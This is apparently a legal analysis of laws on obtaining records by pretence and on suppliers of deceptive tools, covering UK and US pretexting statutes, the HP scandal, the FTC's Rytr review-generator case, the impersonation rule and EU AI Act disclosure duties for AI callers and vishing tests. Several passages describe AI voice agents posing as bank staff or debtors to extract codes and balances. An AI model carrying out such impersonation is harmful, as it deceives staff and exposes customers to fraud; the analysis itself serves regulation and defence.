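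The scheme's design gives little reason to expect better tests. The 2017 draft would have required individual penetration testers to be licensed and to have prescribed qualifications and practical experience. Some respondents objected that licensing could hold back the industry, according to SecurityBrief UK. The government dropped the individual licences that November, in MCI and CSA's *Public Consultation Paper on the Draft Cybersecurity Bill* (2017), and the minister later added that licensing individuals would be impractical in such a global industry. When the scheme began in 2022, CSA deliberately imposed no quality requirements. The Cyber Trust mark will be the first such requirement, but it certifies how well a company protects itself, so a firm could hold it and still run poor tests.

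In 2022 Teo Xiang Zheng of Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singapore security company, told Computer Weekly that the licence was a step towards higher standards. This was a prediction by someone in the industry, where established companies can benefit from rules that burden newcomers. A comparison of the flaws testers found, or the complaints clients made, before and after licensing would be better evidence. CSA's two closing notes include neither these figures nor the number of licences it has refused or revoked.

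The argument that the licence reduces misuse is somewhat stronger, although it too rests on reasoning rather than data. The check on officers can keep a convicted fraudster from openly running a testing firm. CSA also planned a public list of licensees, which would let a client rule out an impostor before handing over staff telephone numbers. If misuse is suspected, investigators can begin with the records.

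These measures apply to sellers and do little about dishonest buyers. The firm must record its client's name, but the conditions do not expressly require it to find out why the client wants the test. The measures also have no effect on openly criminal platforms such as ATHR. The Act defines a cybersecurity service as one intended mainly to protect a computer or computer system, and ATHR exists to rob people. Its sellers would break other laws in Singapore, but they would probably not commit the offence of testing without a licence.

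## Laws against obtaining personal records by pretence

Before Singapore began licensing people who sell deceptive calls as security tests, Britain and the United States had outlawed selling information obtained through deceptive calls. Lawmakers wrote these laws in the 1990s and 2000s to stop private investigators who called banks and phone companies, pretended to be the customer, and sold the records. That trade is the closest precedent for the market in deceptive agent services, because its sellers advertised openly and many of their clients were respectable firms.

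### The British trade

*What price privacy?* (2006), a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, described the trade in personal records. Much of the evidence came from the home of a private detective in Hampshire, whose ledgers showed who had asked for information, what they received and what they paid. His customers included 305 named journalists. The ICO's follow-up report, *What price privacy now?* (2006), put the Daily Mail first in a list of publications, with 952 transactions. Insurers, lenders and local councils pursuing unpaid tax also bought information from such investigators, as did criminals who wanted to intimidate witnesses.

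An unlisted telephone number cost the customer £65 to £75, and £40 of that went to the person who obtained it. Details of a mobile phone account cost £750. Some information came from corrupt employees, but investigators more often used pretexting, known in Britain as blagging. Automation could remove most of the caller's fee, which was a large part of the price. In the ViKing experiment, a successful AI call cost about a dollar or less.

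One of the ICO's cases began when an insurer doubted a claim for a sunken boat. The insurer hired a law firm, which hired a private detective. The detective passed the job through an unknown contact to a man in Cornwall, who had answered an advertisement promising £500 to £1,000 a week. Someone then rang the claimant's 82-year-old mother and said he was from the tax office and needed her maiden name to process her son's rebate. The caller used the name as a password at the son's bank.

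Investigators trained their callers, and one manual had more than 15 pages of sample scripts and instructions to learn the jargon of the office being called. A caller who knew the jargon kept a job centre employee in Hull on the line for over 90 minutes and obtained details of 140 people. Another investigator, Anthony Clifford, had a female employee make the call when the target was a woman, whereas an AI caller can use the same scripts in any voice.

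### How Hewlett-Packard came to pay for it

In 2005 the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) began looking for the source of leaks from its boardroom. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, HP hired a security consultancy in Boston, which hired Action Research Group, a private investigation firm in Florida, which hired Bryan Wagner. In March 2006 Wagner used a Wall Street Journal reporter's Social Security number to open an online account in the reporter's name and read the reporter's telephone records.

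At a congressional hearing that September (*Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal*, 2006), subcommittee chairman Ed Whitfield said that Patricia Dunn, who chaired HP's board, and the company's general counsel had led the investigation, and that its chief ethics lawyer had run it day to day. In June, the board's outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, had written that HP's pretexting was "well done and within legal limits".

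The law gave some support to this view. The day after the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *Internet Data Brokers and Pretexting* (2006) that no federal civil statute specifically prohibited pretexting for telephone records. General laws against fraud and deceptive business practices could still apply.

Whitfield also rejected the argument that HP did not know how its contractors got the records. He knew of no legitimate way to obtain someone's telephone records without their consent or a subpoena. A buyer could therefore tell from the product alone that someone had probably lied to get it. A buyer could not infer the same from a debtor's new address, because an investigator can find one lawfully.

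HP agreed to pay California $14.5 million, most of it for future privacy investigations, according to JURIST's *HP agrees to settle California pretexting suit* (2006). MIT Technology Review's *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director's resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007) reports that the criminal charges against Dunn did not lead to a conviction. Wagner pleaded guilty in January 2007 but was not sentenced until December 2012, when he got three months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner, Employee And Contractor Of Private Investigative Firm Sentenced* (2012) adds that the owner of Action Research Group and his son got three years' probation.

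### The two American statutes

The FTC brought its first pretexting case in 1999, against a firm called Touch Tone, under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Later that year Congress specifically banned pretexting for financial records in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The ban, in section 6821 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to obtain, or try to obtain, a financial institution's customer information about another person by lying to the institution's staff or customers, or by giving staff a forged or stolen document. It also forbids asking someone else to obtain such information, knowing that they will use these methods. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

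The section makes exceptions for:

- law enforcement agencies performing their official duties;
- financial institutions, and their officers, employees and agents, when they obtain the institution's own customer information while testing its security procedures, investigating staff misconduct or recovering information that someone else obtained by deception;
- insurers investigating crime, fraud or false statements, where state law authorises it;
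- information in public securities filings;
- state-licensed private investigators collecting child support, where a court has authorised it and no other law forbids it.

After the HP affair, Congress closed the gap for telephone records with the *Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006* (2007), which makes it a crime to obtain the records by deception, to sell them or to buy them, with up to ten years in prison for each. Buyers and sellers commit the offence if they have "reason to know" that someone obtained the records fraudulently, or if the customer did not authorise the transaction. Whitfield's argument would therefore count against a buyer who claimed not to have asked. The Act also covers opening a customer's online account without permission, as Wagner did, and offences committed abroad.

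The Act exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but has no exception for a phone company that tests its own staff. A tester who tricked a call-centre employee into reading out a real customer's records could break the law even if the company had approved the test. Dummy accounts would reduce this risk. The FTC used them in 2001 to catch brokers who sold bank records. Its investigator posed as a woman who wanted to know her fiancé's balance, and the brokers, or people they hired, rang the bank and claimed to be the fiancé.

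### The British offence

In 1994 Britain made it a crime to obtain personal data by deception. The present offence, in section 170 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), is broader than either American statute because it covers personal data of any kind and does not require a lie. A person commits it by knowingly or recklessly obtaining or disclosing personal data without the consent of the controller, the organisation responsible for the data. It is also an offence to get the data disclosed to someone else without that consent, so a client who commissions the work can be guilty. Selling data obtained in these ways, or advertising it for sale, is an offence too.

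The accused has a defence if the act was necessary to prevent or detect crime, had legal authority or was justified in the public interest. There are further defences for journalism and for anyone who reasonably believed that the controller would have consented. The ICO warned in 2006 that an insurer could not rely on a mere suspicion of fraud, and that debt collection did not count as detecting crime.

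### Permission from whoever holds the records

The American exception for a bank that tests itself takes only a few lines, whereas Wassenaar's members needed four years to narrow their entries on intrusion software. The exception can be short because section 6821 protects particular records, each with a known holder, and does not have to describe a tool. An investigator can ask the bank whether it ordered the call. The answer does not depend on the caller's technology, so an exception from 1999 can apply unchanged to an AI caller. A tool has no equivalent holder, and an exception for it would have to anticipate every use, since the same AI caller may ring a bank one day and a hospital the next.

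British law needs no exception for authorised tests, because a tester who obtains a bank's records commits the offence only if the bank has not consented.

These rules still leave testing firms with some risk. A firm hired by a bank must count as the bank's "agent" to use the American exception, so its contract should make that clear. The exception also protects only tests of the institution's own security. Threatcop's simulated support agents can pose as an employee's bank. If a manufacturer bought such a test and the simulated agent persuaded an employee to give real account details, the testing firm might violate section 6821, because the manufacturer cannot give permission on the bank's behalf.

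The record holder's permission also does not protect everyone affected. The ICO noted in 2006 that the law technically treated the organisation holding the records as the victim, rather than the person whose details the caller obtained. A bank can therefore let a tester hear a customer's balance without asking the customer.

Researchers who test an organisation uninvited have less protection. Section 172 of the British Act gives them a defence if they identify people in anonymised data to test whether the anonymisation works. They must not intend damage or distress, must reasonably believe that the work is in the public interest, and must report it promptly, within 72 hours where feasible. Parliament wrote no such defence for someone who rings a call centre to see whether it gives away records, so that person would have to rely on the general public-interest defence.

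### Enforcement, and whether the trade shrank

British courts punished the offence lightly. Between November 2002 and January 2006 the ICO obtained 22 convictions, and only two led to fines totalling more than £5,000. The detective in the boat case received a conditional discharge and paid £1,200 in costs. One finance company was then paying an investigation firm about £50,000 a month, at £35 for each address. The ICO asked for prison sentences of up to two years because fines on this scale were a minor business cost.

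Later, courts sometimes confiscated the profits as well. Michael Isaacs, a tracing agent who worked for the Royal Bank of Scotland, used voice-changing software to impersonate people to utilities, councils and doctors' surgeries. ICO's *Michael Isaacs* reports a fine of £10,560 and a confiscation order for £38,000 in 2023, seven years after the bank complained about his reports. An earlier confiscation order against another investigator, Barry Spencer, was for more than £69,000, although his company was fined only £100, according to the ICO.

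In the United States, FTC staff searched more than 1,000 websites and 500 advertisements and found about 200 firms offering to sell people's bank or asset information (FTC, 2001). The agency warned the firms and then sued three brokers. By September 2006 it had brought more than a dozen cases under the 1999 ban, and a referral to the Justice Department had led to one guilty plea. Its civil cases did not always recover much money. In one, a seller of telephone records had to pay only $25,000 of a $222,381 judgment because it could not afford the rest (eWeek, *Company Settles Pretexting Case with the FTC*).

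Some sellers appear to have moved to records that the 1999 ban did not cover. Information Search, a Maryland company, settled with the FTC in 2002 over bank records, and in 2006 the FTC sued it again over telephone records. One company is weak evidence about the whole market, but its history suggests that a law protecting one type of record can push sellers towards another.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2001 count, so the effect of these laws on the size of the American trade is unknown. Section 6826 of the same title requires the FTC and the Attorney General to report their enforcement actions to Congress every year, but even a complete set of these reports would not show how many sellers there were. No count of prosecutions under the 2006 Act appears to be public either. The HP defendants had acted before it became law.

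British evidence is also limited. The media-law blog Inforrm judged in *The trade in personal data* (2011) that there had been little progress since the ICO's reports. Several recent cases have involved insiders. The ICO's *Qonain Hussain* (2025) describes an accident-claims handler who was fined £1,500 after opening 1,550 customer records, many of them outside working hours. Insider cases may be appearing because telephone deception became harder as organisations improved their checks, or because insiders leave a trail in the computer system and are easier to catch.

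### AI callers and the firms that supply them

The American ban on financial pretexting and the British offence both cover a person who tells an AI caller to pose as a bank's customer and obtain the customer's balance. Neither requires the accused to speak the words personally, and Isaacs was convicted even though he used software.

These laws are harder to apply when an AI agent chooses the deception itself. Suppose a creditor asks an agent to find out how much a debtor has in the bank, and the agent rings the bank and claims to be the debtor. American prosecutors would have to prove that the creditor broke the law "knowingly and intentionally". In Britain recklessness is enough, which could cover a creditor who realised that the agent might lie and did nothing to prevent it. A creditor who read the transcript and kept a record of the balance could also commit the British offence of retaining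 personal data without the consent of the data controller, in this case the bank.

Section 6821 may have another gap if the bank also uses AI to answer its telephone. It prohibits lies to an "officer, employee, or agent" of the bank, and a court might decide that software is none of these. The British offence avoids this problem because it depends on consent, not on who was deceived.

The supplier's liability depends partly on where the software runs. If the vendor's computers make the call and store the transcript, the vendor arguably obtains the records itself, though a criminal case would still depend on what it knew or, in Britain, what risks it ignored. A company that only sells software for others to install obtains no records, and none of these laws specifically prohibits supplying the means of deception. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knowingly helped its customer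 commit the offence. ATHR's share of the profits would be strong evidence of that. A testing firm would have a good defence if a customer had fooled it with a forged authorisation. The FTC could also try to rely on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities.

All these laws protect information, so they do not cover every deceptive call. An AI caller that persuades an accounts department to wire money may obtain no personal records, so prosecutors would have to charge its operator with fraud.

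## When the supplier of a tool is liable for deception: the FTC and Rytr

The FTC could try to use the doctrine of means and instrumentalities against a company that sells software for deceptive calls but doesn't make the calls itself. The doctrine rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traces it to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

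The FTC applied this doctrine to an AI tool in a case against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, it accused Rytr of breaking the law, and that December it banned one of the company's features. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC lifted the ban and said that the facts in its own complaint showed no violation.

### The review generator

Rytr's service produced 43 kinds of text, including emails, story plots and customer reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, users of the review feature chose a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "worried", typed in a few keywords and received up to three versions. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and got a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another asked for a review of a roofing company and got one written as if by a roofer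 who had used the company for over two years.

Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, and another produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services.

The complaint charged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive consumers. It also charged that the feature was an unfair practice. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

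Three of the five commissioners supported the complaint. Rytr, which had already withdrawn the feature, agreed to settle. On 16 December 2024 the FTC approved a final order that banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Because Rytr settled, no court examined the FTC's theory.

### Fake reviews or first drafts

The majority's case rested on the claim that the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", where "de minimis" means negligible. An honest review reports the reviewer's experience, but the tool could generate a review without any information about that experience. Truth in Advertising (2024), an American consumer group, stressed this point in a comment supporting the order. The 83,000 reviews of movers also support the majority, since no customer could have had that many experiences to report. One subscriber signed up with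 a business email address and generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name. Readers could not tell such reviews from real ones, so they might waste money on poor products while honest businesses lost sales. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that fake reviews persist because those responsible, including platforms that tolerate or help them, face too few consequences.

Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the majority had condemned a product merely because someone could use it to deceive, and that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils, paper, printers and smartphones. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, which could copy television programmes illegally. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that selling the recorder did not infringe copyright, because it also had substantial lawful uses. He said that many people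 find reviews hard to write and can correct the tool's first draft before they post it. He also argued that the majority's theory threatened free speech, because the FTC could use it to ban Microsoft Word.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that even an inaccurate draft could help. A dog owner who reads that a shampoo reduces shedding may remember that their own dog has been shedding more, and mention that in the review. Both dissenters pointed out that the complaint did not identify any published review.

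The comparison with pencils goes too far. The order banned one feature and left Rytr free to sell the rest of its writing assistant. Rytr also had records of what its subscribers generated, whereas a pencil maker never learns what its customers write. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used".

But the majority claimed more than it could show. A customer who had used a dog shampoo could legitimately enter true keywords and correct the result. Few subscribers may have worked that way, but the complaint gave no figures. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the tool really had no legitimate use, so the two sides disagreed about the evidence as well as the law.

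### The reversal and its three tests

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson was chairman by then, and on 22 December 2025 he and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, set aside the Rytr order with Rytr's consent. *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that in the past 25 years the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify it.

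The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejected the charge of unfairness because the complaint showed no likely injury and ignored the tool's benefits. On means and instrumentalities, it listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

1. **Deceptive material.** The supplier gives sellers false marketing material, which they use to deceive consumers. In one case, a supplier gave retailers a misleading list price and they repeated it to customers.
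2. **An inherently deceptive product.** The older cases concern punch boards, which manufacturers made for shops to use in illegal lotteries. A product with a legitimate use that benefits consumers does not qualify.
3. **Knowledge.** The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. Ferguson's example is a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another company. It knew that the company was using the name to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's own, and did nothing.

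The order found that Rytr fitted none of these. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, and its tool could produce an honest draft. The complaint showed that some subscribers generated thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they were using the reviews to deceive anyone.

This last finding concerns what the FTC alleged, so it does not rule out a better case on similar facts. The FTC could have argued that when a company's records show a customer generating thousands of reviews of its own business, the company has reason to know what the reviews are for. The FTC would still have needed evidence that the customer posted some of them.

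The order lists "at least" three situations, so there may be others. It is not a court ruling, and later commissioners could read Section 5 more broadly. For now it gives suppliers a strong defence. Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability* advises companies under investigation to consider arguing that their product has many legitimate uses. Hogan Lovells expects that state regulators may bring more cases under similar state laws.

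### The three tests and AI callers

The Rytr order concerned written reviews, so the answers below about AI callers are inferences, and a court might disagree with any of them. The table covers ATHR, a firm that sells staff tests, and a general voice agent that any business can use to make calls. In the last case, suppose the vendor's logs contain repeated calls in which one customer's agent claims to be from a bank and asks for six-digit codes.

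| Test | ATHR | Staff-testing vendor | General voice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive material | Met: ATHR supplies the script and the copied login pages | Probably not met while the client uses the pretexts only on its own staff | Probably not met if the customer writes the instructions |
| Inherently deceptive product | Met: the package exists to steal passwords and codes | Not met: authorised tests are a legitimate use | Not met: most customers make honest calls |
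| Knowledge | Met: the sellers take a share of the profits | Met only if the vendor ignores signs of misuse | Depends on what the logs contain and what the vendor did about them |

ATHR meets all three tests, but its sellers hide their identity, and an FTC order would have little effect on them if the agency could not find them.

A testing vendor has a weaker defence than Rytr under the first test, because it may supply the false story ready-made, whereas Rytr could say that its customers decided what to publish. Deceiving a client's own staff with the client's permission is probably not a deceptive practice against consumers, but the vendor loses that protection if a thief opens an account with a forged authorisation and uses the same scripts on the public. In a 1999 decision, the FTC said that whoever originates a false statement is liable for passing it on "with knowledge or reason to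 expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". A vendor could reply that it had no reason to expect this if it had checked the customer's authority over the telephone numbers, but its answer would be much weaker if it let customers call any number.

The general-purpose voice agent is the hardest case. Rytr's records showed how many reviews a subscriber generated, but not whether anyone read them. A voice vendor's logs may contain the whole deception, including the false claim, the request for a code and the victim's reply. Such logs would supply the evidence that the Rytr complaint lacked.

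Banks do ring customers about suspicious activity, so the words of a call may not show that it is fraudulent. The vendor also needs to know who its customer is. If an unverified customer's agent claims to be from three banks in one afternoon, the vendor has good reason to suspect fraud. If one of those banks then complains and the vendor keeps the account open, the vendor is in a similar position to the clockmaker.

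It is less clear whether logs that nobody at the vendor reads count as reason to know. If they do not, a vendor that never looks is legally safer than one that monitors its customers. Courts could remove this incentive not to look by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Wassenaar exemption for mass-market software creates a similar incentive.

AI callers also differ from Rytr's tool because nobody edits what they say on a live call before the victim hears it. Holyoak's defence of Rytr relied on a person who reads each draft and decides whether to post it. Without that person, the vendor could be more liable. If the vendor's computers make the call, the FTC could argue that the vendor itself made the false statement, and would then not need the doctrine of means and instrumentalities. The vendor would reply that the customer wrote the instructions and that it only carried the call,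 as a telephone company does.

Means-and-instrumentalities liability may also not cover calls made to companies. The cases mostly concern consumers, and a help-desk employee who gives away an employer's password is not obviously a consumer.

### The impersonation rule

The FTC has also tried to put supplier liability into a rule. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) prohibits anyone from falsely posing as a government body or a business, or as an employee of either, in a way that matters to a commercial transaction. A thief who claims to be from a company's IT desk could therefore violate it. So could a tester who uses a courier's name, although the tester could argue that a security exercise involves no such transaction.

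The rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties and recover victims' money more quickly. Faster recovery matters because in 2021 the Supreme Court restricted the agency's main way of recovering money. By late October 2026, the FTC said it had won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect, according to Newsroom America.

An October 2022 draft would also have prohibited anyone from providing the means and instrumentalities for impersonation. It did not say what the supplier had to know. More than 20 comments addressed this provision, and most supported it in some form. Some supporters pointed out that foreign fraudsters, whom American courts cannot reach, often depend on American payment processors and internet providers. But many respondents feared that the wording would make suppliers liable even if they did not know what their customers were doing. The Consumer Technology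 Association, an industry group, proposed limiting liability to companies that know, or "consciously avoid knowing", that they are making representations used in impersonation fraud.

The FTC left the provision out of the final rule in March 2024 to consider it further, saying it knew of no other rule with a similar provision. On the day it published the final rule, it proposed a narrower version. The Federal Register's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) sets out the new text, under which a supplier would break the rule only if it knew or had reason to know that someone would use its goods or services for unlawful impersonation. This standard closely resembles the third test in the Rytr order. Ferguson cited the proposal in his dissent as evidence that the FTC itself thought knowledge was necessary.

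The proposal would have barely changed which suppliers were breaking the law, because the FTC already considered it illegal to provide the means of deception. It would have added civil penalties, which are not available for a violation of Section 5 alone. It would also have extended the rule to impersonation of individuals, including invented ones, which would cover an AI caller that imitates a grandchild or an AI agent that poses as a romantic partner. Consumers reported losing almost $5 billion to romance scams between 2019 and 2023.

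The provision on suppliers is still not in force. Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* (1 December 2026) says the existing rule targets the scammers themselves. The FTC announced on 24 September that it was considering an update, but this update concerns online platforms (FTC, 2026). According to Truth in Advertising, a notice published on 1 October seeks views on regulating the search engines, social networks and marketplaces through which impersonation scams reach people. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the notice as saying that platforms profit from optimising advertisements whether or not the advertiser is legitimate.

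Truth in Advertising supports such rules. When it searched Google for "passport application", the first sponsored result was for a private company called Gov+, and it appeared above the State Department's site. Google labels some such advertisements "Not a government website", but this one had no such label.

A rule for these platforms would not cover a company that sells AI callers, unless the FTC widened it. The same reasoning would apply, however, because a company that charges by the minute also earns money from a fraudulent call while the victim bears the loss. Any change is probably some way off, since the FTC took more than two years to finish the present rule after publishing the equivalent first notice in December 2021.

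### The British offences

Under British law, supplying a tool for fraud or hacking can be a crime. Sections 6 and 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, concern "articles" for use in fraud. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 concerns articles for use in computer offences, such as unauthorised access. In both Acts, "article" includes a computer program. The offences differ mainly in what the accused must know, intend or believe.

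| Offence | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud Act, section 6 | Possessing or controlling an article for use in fraud | A general intention that someone will use it for fraud | 5 years |
| Fraud Act, section 7 | Making, adapting, supplying or offering an article | Knowing that its design is for use in fraud, or intending that someone will use it for fraud | 10 years |
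| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(1) | Making, adapting, supplying or offering an article | Intending that someone will use it for a computer offence | 2 years |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(2) | Supplying or offering an article | Believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer offence | 2 years |

ATHR's sellers would probably commit the section 7 offence on either ground. They know they designed the package for fraud, and their share of the profits is evidence that they intend their customers to commit it. A testing firm that supplies its AI caller for an authorised test should be safe. Its product is designed to deceive, but fraud also requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or cause a loss.

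Suppose the vendor of the general voice agent believes that one customer is probably stealing passwords, but keeps the account open for the fees. Section 7 would be hard to apply, because the product was not designed for fraud and the vendor does not positively want the thefts to happen. The mental element of section 3A(2) is easier to meet, because it requires only a belief that a computer offence is likely, and logging in with a stolen password is such an offence. If the customer is instead persuading people to transfer money, there may be no computer offence, in which case section 3A would not apply.

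Section 3A(2) worried security researchers, because someone who publishes a testing tool may well believe that some criminals will use it. The Act does not specify how likely the misuse must be. Crown Prosecution Service guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the article solely for crime, whether it is on sale through legitimate channels, and whether it is in wide use for lawful purposes. These factors protect established testing products better than a new tool by an unknown researcher.

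The American knowledge test is stricter on careless suppliers than section 3A(2). A vendor that should have noticed the fraud but did not may have had "reason to know" under the American test, but it lacked the belief that a crime was likely, which section 3A(2) requires. The difference is defensible, since a conviction under section 3A can lead to prison, while the FTC can only bring civil cases.

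The British offences leave a gap for hosted tools. A vendor that runs the AI caller on its own computers may never supply the program to anyone, and section 3A(2) covers only supplying or offering an article. The vendor could still be guilty of making or possessing one, but those offences require intention or, under section 7, knowledge that the article was designed for fraud. Prosecutors could use the general offences of assisting crime in the Serious Crime Act 2007. One of these applies when a person believes that an offence will be committed and that their own act will assist it, so it might not cover a vendor that merely thought fraud was likely.

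## Duties to disclose an AI, and who is exempt

A vendor's liability under the American and British rules on suppliers depends mostly on what it knew or intended. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act adds a duty that applies regardless of knowledge or intent: companies that sell conversational AI systems must build them so that people learn they are talking to an AI. A vendor can therefore break EU law by selling an AI caller that passes for human, even if it has vetted every customer.

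### Article 50 of the AI Act

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system and decides what to use it for. If a bank tests its staff with a vendor's AI caller, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 50*, an official web page, gives the current text. Two of its paragraphs bear directly on deceptive agents:

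- **Paragraph 1** requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. It makes an exception where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".
- **Paragraph 4** requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial.

People must receive this information by the time they first interact with the AI or encounter the deepfake. Neither duty applies to systems or uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.

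The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these rules, but they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. For telephone calls, the Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start. A tone or a sentence in the terms of service is not enough. An AI agent should also disclose whom it is acting for, and it must say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

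The Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases as covering only situations with "almost no doubt left". People may know that AI callers exist and still fail to recognise one. The small experiment in which listeners did little better than chance at identifying synthetic voices supports this caution.

The Act's definition of "deepfake" refers to content that resembles "existing" people, but the Commission interprets this to include people who could plausibly exist. A copy of a manager's voice is clearly a deepfake, and a realistic voice for an invented IT technician probably is too. Angene (2026), in the law firm commentary *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, singles out paragraph 4 as directly relevant to employers.

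Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, left both duties unchanged. It gave extra time only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in synthetic content, and only to systems already on the market. That extra time ended on 2 December 2026, so the whole article now applies. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone can complain to the national authority, including an employee who received a call.

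Systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research are exempt. One of the Commission's examples is a study of whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human. Experiments like the one with ViKing could therefore continue without disclosure, subject to research ethics and data protection law. The exemption would not cover a company that used the same system to test its customers' staff.

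### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) goes beyond disclosure and bans some systems outright. Since February 2025 it has been illegal to sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
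3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Romance-baiting by an AI agent fits the first ban well and often fits the second. Fraud was already a crime, but Article 5 also applies to the company that puts the system on the market, which can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

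An authorised test usually does not meet the last condition, because an employee who reveals a password suffers no significant harm if the tester discards it. The test could meet the condition if the employer dismissed people who failed it, or if it used a false story about a relative in danger.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI caller that adapted to an employee's words would be outside this ban, but one that detected anxiety in the employee's voice and pressed harder would probably violate it.

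### Whether an authorised vishing test is lawful

The Commission gives dozens of examples in its guidelines, but none concerns an authorised phishing or vishing test. The text supports several readings.

Read literally, Article 50 prohibits a test in which the AI passes for human. The AI interacts directly with the employee, and it isn't obviously an AI because the tester has tried to hide that. Article 50 makes no exception for tests the employer has permitted. The 2013 definition of intrusion software also made no exception for permission, but the omission is easier to defend in Article 50, because the duty protects the employee and the employer cannot waive the employee's rights.

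Advance notice may not be enough for a vishing test, even if a bank writes to its staff that an AI will ring them at some point this year and pretend to be a colleague. A vendor could point out that the article sets a latest time for telling people but no earliest one, and that the Commission accepts that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually suffice. But the Commission also expects a notice at the start of each session, rejects vague general statements, and requires disclosure whenever the person seems likely to be misled, which is what a vishing test is meant to do. The duty to answer honestly when asked is less of a problem, because an employee who asks whether the caller is a machine has arguably passed the test already.

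The Australian vendor CanIPhish's system comes close to meeting these requirements. According to its *AI Transparency Statement* (2026), employees must opt in twice by text message before they receive any simulated call. CanIPhish tells them in a leaflet that the voice will be an AI and that they can end the exercise by saying "stop calling me" and confirming it. The opt-in also secures the consent of the person deceived, which most commercial tests lack. But it makes the results less reliable, because employees who volunteer may be more careful than those who don't. The vendor Keepnet recommends a weaker form of consent, in which staff know that a test may come but not when.

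CanIPhish published its statement in April 2026, before the guidelines, and parts of it now look doubtful. The company describes itself as a deployer because it builds on other companies' models. Under the guidelines, however, a company that supplies an AI application under its own name is a provider, so CanIPhish is responsible for the design duty in paragraph 1. The statement also mentions telling employees after the simulation, which is good practice but too late to satisfy Article 50.

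Testers might also rely on the exception for fighting crime, since a test helps to prevent fraud and the article does not specify who must operate the system. But the Commission discusses only public authorities, and it expects a law that states the purposes and circumstances of the use and protects other people's rights. Most tests are instead authorised by a contract between a client and a vendor. The threat-led tests that EU law requires of some financial firms have a stronger claim to the exception because a regulator approves their scope, although that law does not expressly permit undisclosed AI callers.

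The exception for obvious cases helps testers least. The Commission would apply it to trained staff using an internal AI assistant, because they know what they are using. Even an employee who expects a test cannot know whether a particular call is a test, because the real IT desk also calls employees.

The literal reading fits the text best, so a vendor that sells unannounced AI test calls in the EU takes a serious legal risk. Specific advance notice would reduce the risk but not remove it. Building the caller in-house would not help, because an organisation that develops an AI system for its own use also counts as a provider.

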